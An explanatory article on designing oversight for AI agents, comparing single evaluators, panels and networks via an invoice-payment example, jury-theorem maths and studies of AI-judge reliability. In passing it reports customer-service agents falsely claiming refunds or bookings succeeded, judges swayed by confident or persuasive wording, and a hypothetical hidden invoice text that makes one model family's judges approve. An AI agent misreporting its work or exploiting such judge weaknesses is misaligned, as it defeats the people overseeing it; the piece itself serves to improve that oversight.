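# One evaluator, a panel or a network: how many evaluators an AI agent needs and how to arrange them

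## What does it mean for one, several or a network of evaluators to oversee an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over several steps. A large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text, chooses each step, and the agent carries it out using tools such as e-mail, databases or payment systems. Agents make mistakes, so the companies that use them need to check their work. An *evaluator* is a person, AI model or program that checks an agent's work and gives a verdict, a score or a list of faults. An evaluator that is a language model is called an *AI judge*.

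A company can rely on one evaluator, a panel or a network. In a *panel*, several evaluators judge separately and the company combines their verdicts. In a *network*, some evaluators see, check or vouch for what others report. The pattern of who sees or checks whom is the network's *topology*. Every added evaluator requires more money and time, and one that repeats the mistakes of the others adds little.

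### An invoice to pay

Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at $120 each, but only 90 arrive, and the warehouse signs for that number. The supplier sends an invoice for all 100, and the company's AI agent proposes to pay the full $12,000. The correct amount is $10,800. Someone must decide whether the payment goes out.

Accountants' standard test for this is the three-way match. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires three documents to agree before the finance office pays for delivered goods: the purchase order, the vendor's invoice and a receiving report signed by the end user. The chairs fail this test because the receiving report lists 90 and the invoice lists 100. Services such as consulting or repairs come with no receiving report, so the university compares only the order and the invoice. If those two agree, the supplier billed for what the buyer ordered, but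 nobody has confirmed that the work was done.

Agents already handle payments of this kind. *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026) describes a pilot by Visa and the billing firms BILL and Billtrust, in which agents start and complete invoice payments with no human authentication. The agents pay only invoices that the buyer has already approved, according to *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026). If an approval were wrong, no one else would check it before the payment went through. Payouts.com sells agents that also do some of the checking. They match invoices against purchase orders and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits, according to *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026). Customers are somewhat warier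 of letting AI pay bills than of letting it track them. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses, cited in *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (PYMNTS, 2026), 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills, and 21% wanted it to pay them.

### Who sees what, and who decides

With a single evaluator, a clerk in the accounts department sees the agent's proposal and whatever documents come with it, and decides alone whether to approve the payment. If the clerk opens the receiving report, they stop the payment. But if the agent's summary lists the goods as received and the clerk checks no further, the $12,000 payment goes through.

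An AI judge in the clerk's position has the same difficulty. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that score only the material they are given with judges that run checks and gather their own evidence before giving a verdict. However capable a judge is, it can't learn about the ten missing chairs from the invoice and the agent's summary alone, but it could look them up if it had access to the warehouse database.

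Accountants have long advised against letting people check their own work, and by the same principle an AI agent needs at least one evaluator other than itself. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the rules for financial controls in federal agencies. Under its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), managers should assign authorizing, recording and reviewing transactions, and handling the assets involved, to different people so that no one person controls every key part of a transaction. Riskier transactions may also need approval at several levels. PYMNTS warned in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments undoes this separation, because it combines all of those powers in one identity.

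A panel of three could review the same file: a program that runs the three-way match, an AI judge that reads the invoice and the correspondence with the supplier, and the clerk. Each records a verdict without seeing the other two, and a formula that the company chose in advance turns the three verdicts into a decision. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of evaluators. If the program correctly objects and the other two approve, the company pays $12,000 under majority voting, but not under a rule that lets a single objection stop a payment.

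In a network, information also passes between the evaluators. The same invoice could travel in any of these ways:

| Topology | Who sees what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The program checks the file; the AI judge reads the file and the program's result; the clerk reads the file and both results | The clerk, at the end of the chain |
| Star | The program, the AI judge and the clerk each report to a finance manager and don't see one another's reports | The manager |
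| Tree | Two evaluators check the goods and report to one team leader; two more check the supplier's identity and bank details and report to another; the manager reads the leaders' reports | The manager |
| Fully connected | The program's result is open to all; the AI judge and the clerk read every verdict with its reasons and may revise their own | All three, by a vote after the exchange |

In both the star and the panel, three evaluators work separately. The panel combines their votes with a formula, which can only count them, while the star has a finance manager at its centre who can ask why the program rejected the payment, learn about the ten chairs and stop the payment even though the other two evaluators approved it. A careless manager can also approve a payment that all three rejected. In the tree, the manager has less to read because a team leader summarises the evaluations, but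 the summary may leave out the chairs.

Researchers have built versions of these arrangements. *MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 AI models with a network in which an "interviewer" model asks the model under test harder and harder questions until it fails. A separate supervisor model receives messages from the interviews and watches for repetitive or unsuitable questions. The network can be a line, a star, a tree or a hybrid, and its shape also sets the order of the tests. Other designs give evaluators opposing roles. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews several, including CourtEval, in which a grader gives a first score, a critic attacks it, a defender argues for the work under review, and the grader then scores again. In the chairs example, the critic's only task would be to find a reason not to pay.

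Connections between evaluators can spread mistakes as well as corrections. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that densely connected AI systems coordinate quickly but also spread errors quickly, while sparse connections slow the errors down but make it harder for the group to correct itself. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Suppose the AI judge misreads the receiving report as listing 100 chairs. If the clerk reads the judge's explanation before opening the file, the clerk may never count. The judge gets a chance to correct itself if the clerk counts first.

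### Misses, false alarms and errors that coincide

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. An evaluator stops 40 of the faulty payments and passes the other 10, which are *misses*. It also flags 19 of the sound payments, and these flags are *false alarms*. A miss loses money, while a false alarm takes up staff time and keeps a supplier waiting. The evaluator wrongly flags only 2% of the sound payments, but because sound payments are so much more common than faulty ones, about a third of its 59 flags are false.

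A second evaluator with the same record would also miss a fifth of the faulty payments. The two are *independent* if a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. If they are independent, the second should miss a fifth of the 10 faulty payments that got past the first, which leaves 2. *Correlated errors* fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The counts below show how the 50 faulty payments might divide.

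| | Both catch it | Only one catches it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| Correlated errors (an example) | 38 | 4 | 8 |

In both rows, each evaluator misses 10 payments out of 50, so testing them one at a time would give identical scores. To learn whether the second evaluator is worth having, the company has to compare their verdicts case by case. Statisticians sometimes express the loss from shared errors in *effective votes*, the number of independent evaluators that would provide as much information as the panel.

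Even when two evaluators are independent, someone must decide whether one objection is enough to stop a payment. If it is, only 2 faulty payments go through, but the pair holds up about 38 sound ones. If both must object, the pair holds up almost no sound payments but lets 18 faulty ones through.

We have good reason to expect AI judges to make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. For the invoice, the relevant measure is how often two judges are wrong about the same payment, since two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives more direct evidence.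 It compared language models with a cheaper and faster type of automated judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge, even at high effort. The study could not separate the possible causes, which included shared training and overly literal reading.

Evaluators can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence or conditions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes several test runs that seem to fail separately but all fail because the test computer has too little memory. Something similar can happen with consulting invoices, which have no receiving report to confirm delivery. Three evaluators who read the same order and invoice will all approve a bill for work that nobody did, and so would a fourth who read only those two documents.

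### Judging, discovering and keeping the record

People use the word "evaluation" for jobs that differ enough to need different numbers of evaluators.

One job is to judge a given item, such as whether a payment of $12,000 is right. The question has a definite answer, and extra evaluators help to the extent that they catch errors the others miss without adding too many false alarms. If a fixed rule answers the question reliably, as the three-way match does for the number of chairs, one evaluator may be enough.

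Another job is to find faults that nobody has thought to look for. For example, the agent might accept new bank details from any e-mail bearing a supplier's logo. The three-way match would pass every such payment, since the quantities and prices agree, and the money would go to a thief. To find this fault, an evaluator has to look beyond the checklist. A majority vote would do harm here, because an evaluator who notices the trick is right even if nine others miss it. A fault needs to be found only once, because the company can then write a rule against it. Anthropic similarly recommends turning user-reported failures into test cases. User reports reveal problems that the developers did not anticipate, but they are sparse and skew towards severe cases.

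Evaluators can also check the record itself, since every verdict rests on an account of what the agent did, and that account may be wrong. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The invoice agent may log a payment of $10,800 when the bank sent $12,000, or someone may alter the clerk's verdict after the money has gone. GAO asks managers to make sure that recorded transactions occurred, and suggests inspecting access logs periodically to reduce the risk of unauthorized changes. This work depends less on good judgement than on honesty and access to the facts. The number of evaluators needed depends on how many of them might lie, which is why some tamper-evident logs rely on several *witnesses*, who countersign the record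 to confirm its consistency.

### Who does the evaluating, and when

Fixed rules, AI judges and people do most of the checking. In Anthropic's comparison, rules are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid result that doesn't fit the expected pattern. For example, a match program might stop an invoice because the supplier wrote "seating" instead of "chairs". AI judges can handle such variation, but they cost more than rules. They can also give different verdicts on different runs, so users have to calibrate them against human experts. People set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive.

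*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use. Among those who answered the question on evaluation, 74% used human checking, 52% used AI judges and 42% used fixed rules; many used more than one. Most of the agents (68%) ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and answered between July and October 2025, so these percentages are a rough guide to early practice and a weaker guide to the more capable agents of late 2026.

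Outside assessors, such as a company's auditors and the independent organizations that examine AI companies' models, are another group. They don't always judge the work. In the Visa pilot, PYMNTS reported, Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before letting it into a supplier's payment portal. That check establishes whose agent it is, but not whether the supplier delivered every chair.

Evaluators can check an AI agent at different stages, and the harm from a missed error depends on the stage. During training, an AI judge's verdicts can serve as the reward signal, the score that makes a behaviour more or less likely in future. *Agent-as-a-Judge* lists this among the main uses of AI judges. A judge that keeps approving invoices for undelivered goods would teach the agent to pay them. In testing before release, the company can run the agent on invoices whose right answers it already knows, and repeat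 the test after every change. Errors missed at this stage do no immediate harm, but they give the company false confidence in the agent.

Once the agent is in operation, the company can check payments before or after they are made. GAO tells managers to consider preventive checks first, because these generally make the most efficient use of resources, and to add reviews after payment where the risk calls for them. Checking every payment by hand would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save, so companies look for ways to limit how much people have to check. In some of the deployments that Pan and colleagues studied, human experts received the cases on which an AI judge had low confidence, plus a sample of the rest. Under that arrangement, the clerk sees the chair invoice if the judge is unsure about it, but if the judge is confident and wrong, the clerk sees it only if it is in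 the sample.

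## What can a single evaluator do, and where does it fail?

A single evaluator applies one standard to every case, and everyone knows who gave the verdict. Suppose three clerks divide a company's invoices between them, and one accepts a partial delivery as a delivery while the other two don't. Suppliers get different answers depending on which clerk handles the invoice, and the people building the payment agent can't tell which behaviour to aim for. A single clerk may apply the wrong rule, but the company can find out what the rule is and change it.

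hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a lawyer for legal documents or a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot. Colleagues can advise, but the expert decides what counts as good work. A team that thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction may have given its product too broad a scope. Organisations that span several domains or cultures may need several annotators, in which case they should measure how often the annotators agree.

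This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and following it can hide mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had graduate students label 931 recordings of AI agents operating phones as successes or failures. Two students agreed on 88.4% of the labels on average, so one of them was wrong in more than a tenth of comparisons. A single annotator would have made such mistakes too, but there would have been no second label to reveal them.

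An AI judge is fast and inexpensive. Wang and colleagues compared six ways of building one, each on five different language models. In the simplest, the model receives the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, and returns a verdict. This design matched the human labels in up to 90.9% of cases. It was significantly more accurate than more elaborate designs in 15 of 25 comparisons and significantly less accurate in none. With one of the models, it used about 3,500 tokens (the units of text developers charge for) per recording, while one of the elaborate designs used 21,900.

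### Errors that change from run to run

A language model may answer the same question differently each time because it chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models act as judges, comparing pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same pair. The judge never changed its verdict on about three in ten questions, and on a similar number it differed from its majority verdict more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, which makes a judge more likely to change its verdict, and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the variation may come from the order. Judges are more consistent at temperature zero. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude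 Haiku 4.5 at that setting gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs.

Repeating the judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces this kind of error. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. But the majority of 50 is only the judge's usual verdict, and repetition makes that verdict more likely even when it is wrong. If an AI judge stops the invoice for the missing chairs in 80% of runs, a majority of 11 runs will stop it about 99% of the time. If a misleading summary lowers the judge's rate to 30%, a majority of 11 will stop the invoice only about 8% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

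Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge also adds little when its verdicts hardly vary between runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent. One run of the judge at temperature zero caught 86% of the faults, and a majority vote of three runs at a higher temperature caught 84%.

### Errors that repeat

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders. A judge that ignores position should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was 19 percentage points away from that, although its verdicts were almost identical from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 points away. Rerunning Qwen with the answers in the same order would repeat the bias,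 but swapping them exposes it. Position matters mainly when a company compares two agents or two outputs, because a judge that looks at one payment at a time has no first and second answer.

Judges' preference for long answers has faded. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict across the 21 judges, though they tested only one set of instructions. Correcting for length can even make a judge worse at picking out the best answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found this in a collection of machine-written summaries scored by people, where the longer ones tended to be better.

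A judge's preference for its own output is a bigger worry when the agent and the judge run on the same model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text and found this preference in all of them, though its strength varied widely. Some of this apparent favouritism may be error, because a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to misjudge answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, but these accounted for about 90% of the total effect. Using a different model as the judge may not remove the problem, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges also favoured models from their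 own family or models that behave like them.

When evaluators judge agents' work, their most damaging bias may be trust in confident language. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that told customers a refund or booking had gone through when the database showed that it hadn't. It tested whether judges rated these false claims as more suspicious than true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of five judges and five styles of instruction scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. Judges rated a task as more complete if the agent used words such as "successfully", whether or not the task had been done. A simple program that weighs words and phrases scored 0.83, though it had labelled examples to learn from. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may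 do better.

### Harder work, and no answer to compare it with

Some errors come from a lack of skill. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI judges perform as agents' tasks get harder. In each of its 3,808 synthetic tasks, an agent must plan a series of tool calls for a business process such as managing contracts. Every request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are vaguer, but the correct plan stays the same.

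Five models wrote plans. Six judges marked each plan on its choice of tools, the tools' inputs and order, and whether the plan covered the whole request. They marked every plan twice, once with the correct plan for reference and once without. A fixed program marked the same plans by comparing them with the correct one. A judge's agreement is 100% minus the average gap between its marks and the program's. The averages below, over all six judges and five planning models, come from the paper's detailed results.

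| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge has the correct plan | 88.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% |
| Judge has no reference | 90.5% | 86.5% | 78.6% |

Agreement fell by 8 points from easy to hard when judges had the reference, and by 12 when they didn't. Judging without the reference is closer to ordinary use, since a company that already had the correct plan would seldom need an agent to write one.

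On hard requests without a reference, the choice of judge made little difference. All six judges, from a small open model to GPT-5.4, averaged between 78% and 80% agreement. Verma and colleagues describe a ceiling of 77–82% that greater model capacity doesn't raise, though agreement on individual planning models' work ranged from 69% to 85%. One reason for the ceiling is that the instructions told judges to give full marks by default. The planning models made more mistakes on hard requests, and all six judges let many of them pass. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement by 4 to 6 points on the two weakest models' plans, but by no more than 1 point on the other three. Varying the temperature or letting a judge reason at length before marking changed agreement by less than a point in the cases tested, so random variation was not the main problem.

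The reference didn't help every judge. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the program slightly less when they had the correct plan, apparently because they penalized departures from it too harshly. The program is also an imperfect standard. A human annotator who checked 120 of the hard tasks agreed with 92.7% of its marks.

Long tasks are also difficult to judge because the fault may lie in a single step out of a hundred. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, recorded people carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks and then swapped the instructions, so that each recording showed competent work on the wrong request. In one case, the user wanted a triangle in a logo but the recording shows a pentagon being added, and the remaining steps go smoothly. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, scored 92.6% on the simpler tasks and 80.9% on the harder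 ones, where giving the same verdict every time would score 50%. Some drop was to be expected, because the harder tasks were chosen from those that three other models often misjudged. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 10% of the faulty recordings and rejected 28% of the sound ones. At those rates, a company that used it to approve agents' work would catch most failures but also hold up more than a quarter of the good work.

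A judge can also appear to detect some faults when it detects none. Some of the faults that Mohammadi planted, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on their type, but it flagged faultless runs of the same cases just as often. When the same model was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 faultless runs. Mohammadi's agent followed a written procedure, which makes a skipped step easy to spot. Advani's judges were also given the steps, but they had to work out whether the agent had really made a change it claimed to have made.

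A company that wants one good judge also has to choose it, and different tests can rank the candidates differently. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges at matching people's preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth on questions with objectively correct answers.

### When nobody else checks

A lone evaluator's errors go uncaught, and so does any trick that works on it. Yu describes research in which GPT-4 gave high rankings to a meaningless response written in a persuasive style. A supplier who discovered wording that a company's only AI judge always accepts could put it on every invoice. Norman and colleagues warn that a judge's behaviour may also drift, because developers sometimes update the models they host without telling users. The choice of judge also matters in training. When Wang and colleagues trained phone agents using different judges' verdicts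 as the reward, the more accurate judges produced better agents.

Running the judge again doesn't protect against any of this, or correct bias or lack of skill, because every run uses the same model, instructions and documents. Of the four ways a single evaluator can fail, repetition fixes only random variation.

### How far a company can correct a weak judge

A company that knows its AI judge makes mistakes can try to measure them and adjust for them. Suppose it wants to know what share of payments its agent gets right. It has the judge's verdicts on 100,000 payments and an accountant's trusted verdicts on 100 of them. It can take the judge's average over all the payments and add the average difference between the accountant's verdicts and the judge's on the 100 that both checked. This removes the bias. But the correction is uncertain because it rests on only 100 payments, and more verdicts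 from the judge can't reduce that uncertainty much.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how many trusted labels such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. At best, adding the AI verdicts multiplies the effective number of trusted labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the agent, then ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most 2. However many verdicts the AI judge adds, the accountant's 100 are then worth no more than 200 from the accountant alone, so the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels the company needs.

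The gain is often smaller. Suppose the agent gets 900 of every 1,000 payments right, and the judge passes 50 of the 100 faulty payments and flags 50 of the sound ones. The judge's verdict is then correct on 900 payments, but half of its flags are false. Here ρ² is about 0.2 and the multiplier is 1.25, so 100 trusted labels are as useful as 125 would be without the judge. Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below 2 in nearly all their experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on chatbot answers. The clear exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one.

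The proof assumes that:

- every verdict is simply right or wrong, and the trusted labels are correct;
- the company picks the payments for the accountant at random;
- the correction is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average, and doesn't model which kinds of payment the judge finds difficult.

Graded scores help somewhat, but under a similar condition the usual correction method still can't raise the multiplier above 2. The limit is higher when the judge is better than the agent, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes could raise the multiplier to 4. A judge can be better when checking is easier than doing. Comparing 90 chairs with 100 is simpler than handling a whole payment, so a judge with access to the receiving report might well be more accurate than the agent.

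The theorem concerns estimates of an agent's average performance and does not cap the number of bad payments a judge can stop. The judge in the example above stops half of them. Dorner and colleagues also apply the limit to the majority vote of a group of human annotators, so a panel avoids it only if its combined verdict is more accurate than the agent it judges.

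## How much does each added evaluator help in theory?

A panel can be more accurate than any of its members because a majority can outvote one member's mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much more accurate in 1785. His jury theorem, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), has four conditions:

- there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and the majority decides;
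- each evaluator is right more than half the time;
- all the evaluators are equally likely to be right;
- their errors are independent.

If all four hold, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. The theorem uses odd numbers of evaluators to avoid ties.

Suppose each evaluator judges 70% of invoices correctly. In a panel of three, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The table continues the calculation for larger panels and repeats it for evaluators who are right only 30% of the time.

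| Evaluators | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 7 | 87% | 13% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

Adding two evaluators to a single one changes the verdict only if both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong verdict in 14.7% of cases (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) and overturn a right one in 6.3% (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3), for a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. In a larger panel, two more evaluators can change the verdict only when the existing members are split by a single vote. That happens less often as the panel grows, so going from seven evaluators to nine adds only 2.7 points.

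When each evaluator is right less than half the time, adding evaluators overturns more right verdicts than wrong ones, so the panel gets worse as it grows. A misleading summary can make even evaluators with a good overall record wrong more often than right on a given case, as it can with repeated runs of a single judge.

A very large panel can succeed even if its evaluators aren't equally good. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) showed in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that as a panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if its members' average accuracy is above 50%, and zero if that average is below 50%. In a small panel, however, weak members can do harm. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, even with independent errors, so the company would do better to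 rely on the best evaluator alone.

### Why separate evaluators still make the same mistakes

Keeping evaluators apart stops them from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. They may still rely on the same documents, as with the consulting invoices. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists shared methods and shared conditions, such as noise or heat, as reasons their errors can be correlated.

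Suppose five in every six invoices are clear, and each evaluator judges those correctly 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and each evaluator judges it correctly only 20% of the time. Each evaluator is still right 70% of the time overall, but a panel of three is right 76% of the time and a panel of nine 82%, compared with 78% and 90% in Condorcet's calculation. No panel can do better than 83%, because even a very large one is almost always wrong about the misleading invoices, though it is almost always right about the clear ones.

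A later version of the jury theorem, by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, covers cases like this. It assumes that evidence helps evaluators more often than it misleads them. Larger panels are then more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half of any cases in which it points neither way. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) describes a similar, earlier result by Dietrich and Christian List. If all the voters rely on a few unreliable sources, even a very large group can be no more reliable than those sources.

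An evaluator who collects new evidence can raise this limit. A second person adds information by counting the chairs in the warehouse, but adds only another interpretation by reading the first count. Separate counts can still share an error, for instance if both people trust the same mislabelled boxes.

### How often two evaluators miss the same fault

Suppose evaluator A misses a fault with probability pA and evaluator B misses it with probability pB. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability pA·pB. If the misses tend to coincide, the true probability is higher, and statisticians call the difference the covariance:

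covariance = chance that both miss − pA·pB

The correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations multiplied together. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives the chance that both evaluators miss:

**chance that both miss = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))**

*Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) uses the same relation for the chance that two jurors are both right. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to an AI agent and its auditor, which may both miss the same fault.

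If two evaluators each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.44, a value that Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred from a panel of nine AI judges, the share is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. Out of 1,000 faulty payments, the first evaluator lets 100 through. An independent second evaluator would catch 90 of those, one with a ρ of 0.44 would catch about 50, and one with a ρ of 1 would catch none.

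The formula also gives ρ from a count of shared misses. In the earlier example of 50 faulty payments, each evaluator missed 10, or 20%, and in the correlated case both missed the same 8, or 16%. Independent evaluators would both have missed about 4%, so ρ is (0.16 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.75.

An evaluator can add nothing even when its correlation with another is only moderate. Suppose evaluator A misses 10% of faults and evaluator B misses 30%, including every fault that A misses. B catches nothing that A missed, yet ρ is only about 0.51. It can't reach 1 because the two evaluators have different miss rates.

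### How many votes a panel is worth

For larger panels, the same idea leads to the number of effective votes. Score each evaluator 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and take the average over n evaluators. This average varies from case to case. Suppose every evaluator has the same miss rate p, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each score then has a variance of p(1−p), and the variance of the average is:

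p(1−p)/n × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

Without correlation, the bracket equals 1, and the average varies less and less as the panel grows. With correlation, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so adding evaluators smooths out less of the variation. The average of m independent evaluators would have a variance of p(1−p)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives:

**effective votes = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)**

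As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Evaluators | Effective votes at ρ = 0.1 | Effective votes at ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 2.3 |

At ρ = 0.44, going from one evaluator to three adds 0.6 of a vote, and going from nine to 100 adds about a quarter of a vote.

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Kohli (2026) applied it to AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using the average correlation over all pairs of judges. The formula assumes that the pairs are similarly correlated, so Kohli also did a calculation without this assumption, and the two results nearly matched.

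They might not match in a more uneven panel. Suppose a panel has eight copies of one AI judge that always give the same verdict, plus a program whose errors are independent of theirs. The average correlation is 0.78, so the formula gives the nine evaluators about 1.2 effective votes. If the company removed seven of the copies, the remaining judge and the program would have two effective votes. The copies lower the figure because they outnumber the program in the average. The ceiling of 1/ρ also assumes that each added evaluator is as correlated with the panel as the existing members are with one another, so a different type of evaluator could take the panel past it.

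### Why effective votes don't tell you the majority's accuracy

Effective votes describe how much an average varies, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the evaluators are right. Suppose each evaluator is right 60% of the time on half the invoices and 80% of the time on the other half. The correlation between evaluators is about 0.05, so the panel can never have more than 21 effective votes. But each evaluator is right more often than wrong on every invoice, so the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the panel grows.

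Small panels have the same problem. Kaniovski explains that each evaluator's accuracy and the correlation between each pair usually aren't enough to determine how accurate a majority vote will be. The table shows the best and worst possible results over 1,000 payments for three evaluators who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.44 between every pair.

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
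|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 465 | 353 | 0 | 182 | 818 |
| Worst case | 582 | 0 | 353 | 65 | 582 |

The evaluators disagree on 353 payments in both rows. The majority's accuracy could range from 58%, if only one evaluator is right on each of these payments, to 82%, if two are. A single evaluator's accuracy is 70%.

Kaniovski proves two theorems that fill in the missing information with different assumptions. The first assumes that the evaluators' votes have no pattern beyond the correlations between pairs. In the example, the majority is then right 67% of the time, which is worse than one evaluator. Adding evaluators to a positively correlated panel can also make it less accurate under this assumption, until the panel reaches a certain size and further additions help. The second theorem assumes that the votes are as close to independent as the required correlation allows. The majority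 is then right 78% of the time, exactly as if there were no correlation. To find out which result is closer to the truth, a company has to run the whole panel on cases with known answers and count how often the majority is right.

### Faults that no extra evaluator catches

Some faults may get past every evaluator of a given type. For instance, a supplier might hide text in an invoice that makes any AI judge from one model family approve the invoice. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one cause defeats several parts of a system at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the engineers' standard model of these failures to AI auditors.

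In the model, a shared cause makes every evaluator miss the fault with probability γ (gamma). If that doesn't happen, each evaluator misses the fault independently with probability q. A fault gets past k evaluators either because of the shared cause or because all k happen to miss it:

**chance that a fault escapes = γ + (1−γ)·q^k**

Each added evaluator shrinks the second term but not the first, so the chance never falls below γ. Changing the voting rule doesn't help either, because no evaluator on the panel objects to these faults.

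The size of γ depends on what the evaluators share. Suppose a flaw in a shared AI model makes them all miss the same 3% of faults, and a flaw in the shared software that fetches documents makes them all miss the same 1%. If the two flaws act independently, γ is 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4%. If they tend to affect the same faults, γ is lower.

For evaluators with a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, the model gives a γ of about 4.6%, and no number of them can miss less than that. Two of them together miss 4.9% of faults, and three miss 4.7%. Two evaluators with the same miss rate and independent errors would miss only 1%. In the model, adding one independent evaluator can therefore catch more faults than adding any number that share the first one's flaws.

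Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the 1% as an ideal, because even evaluators with no parts in common tend to miss the same hard cases. The most diverse auditor in their model combines AI models from several vendors with a fixed program. On faults that the program can't settle, the agent and this auditor both miss 1.4%. That figure rests on values they chose for illustration, not on tests of real auditors.

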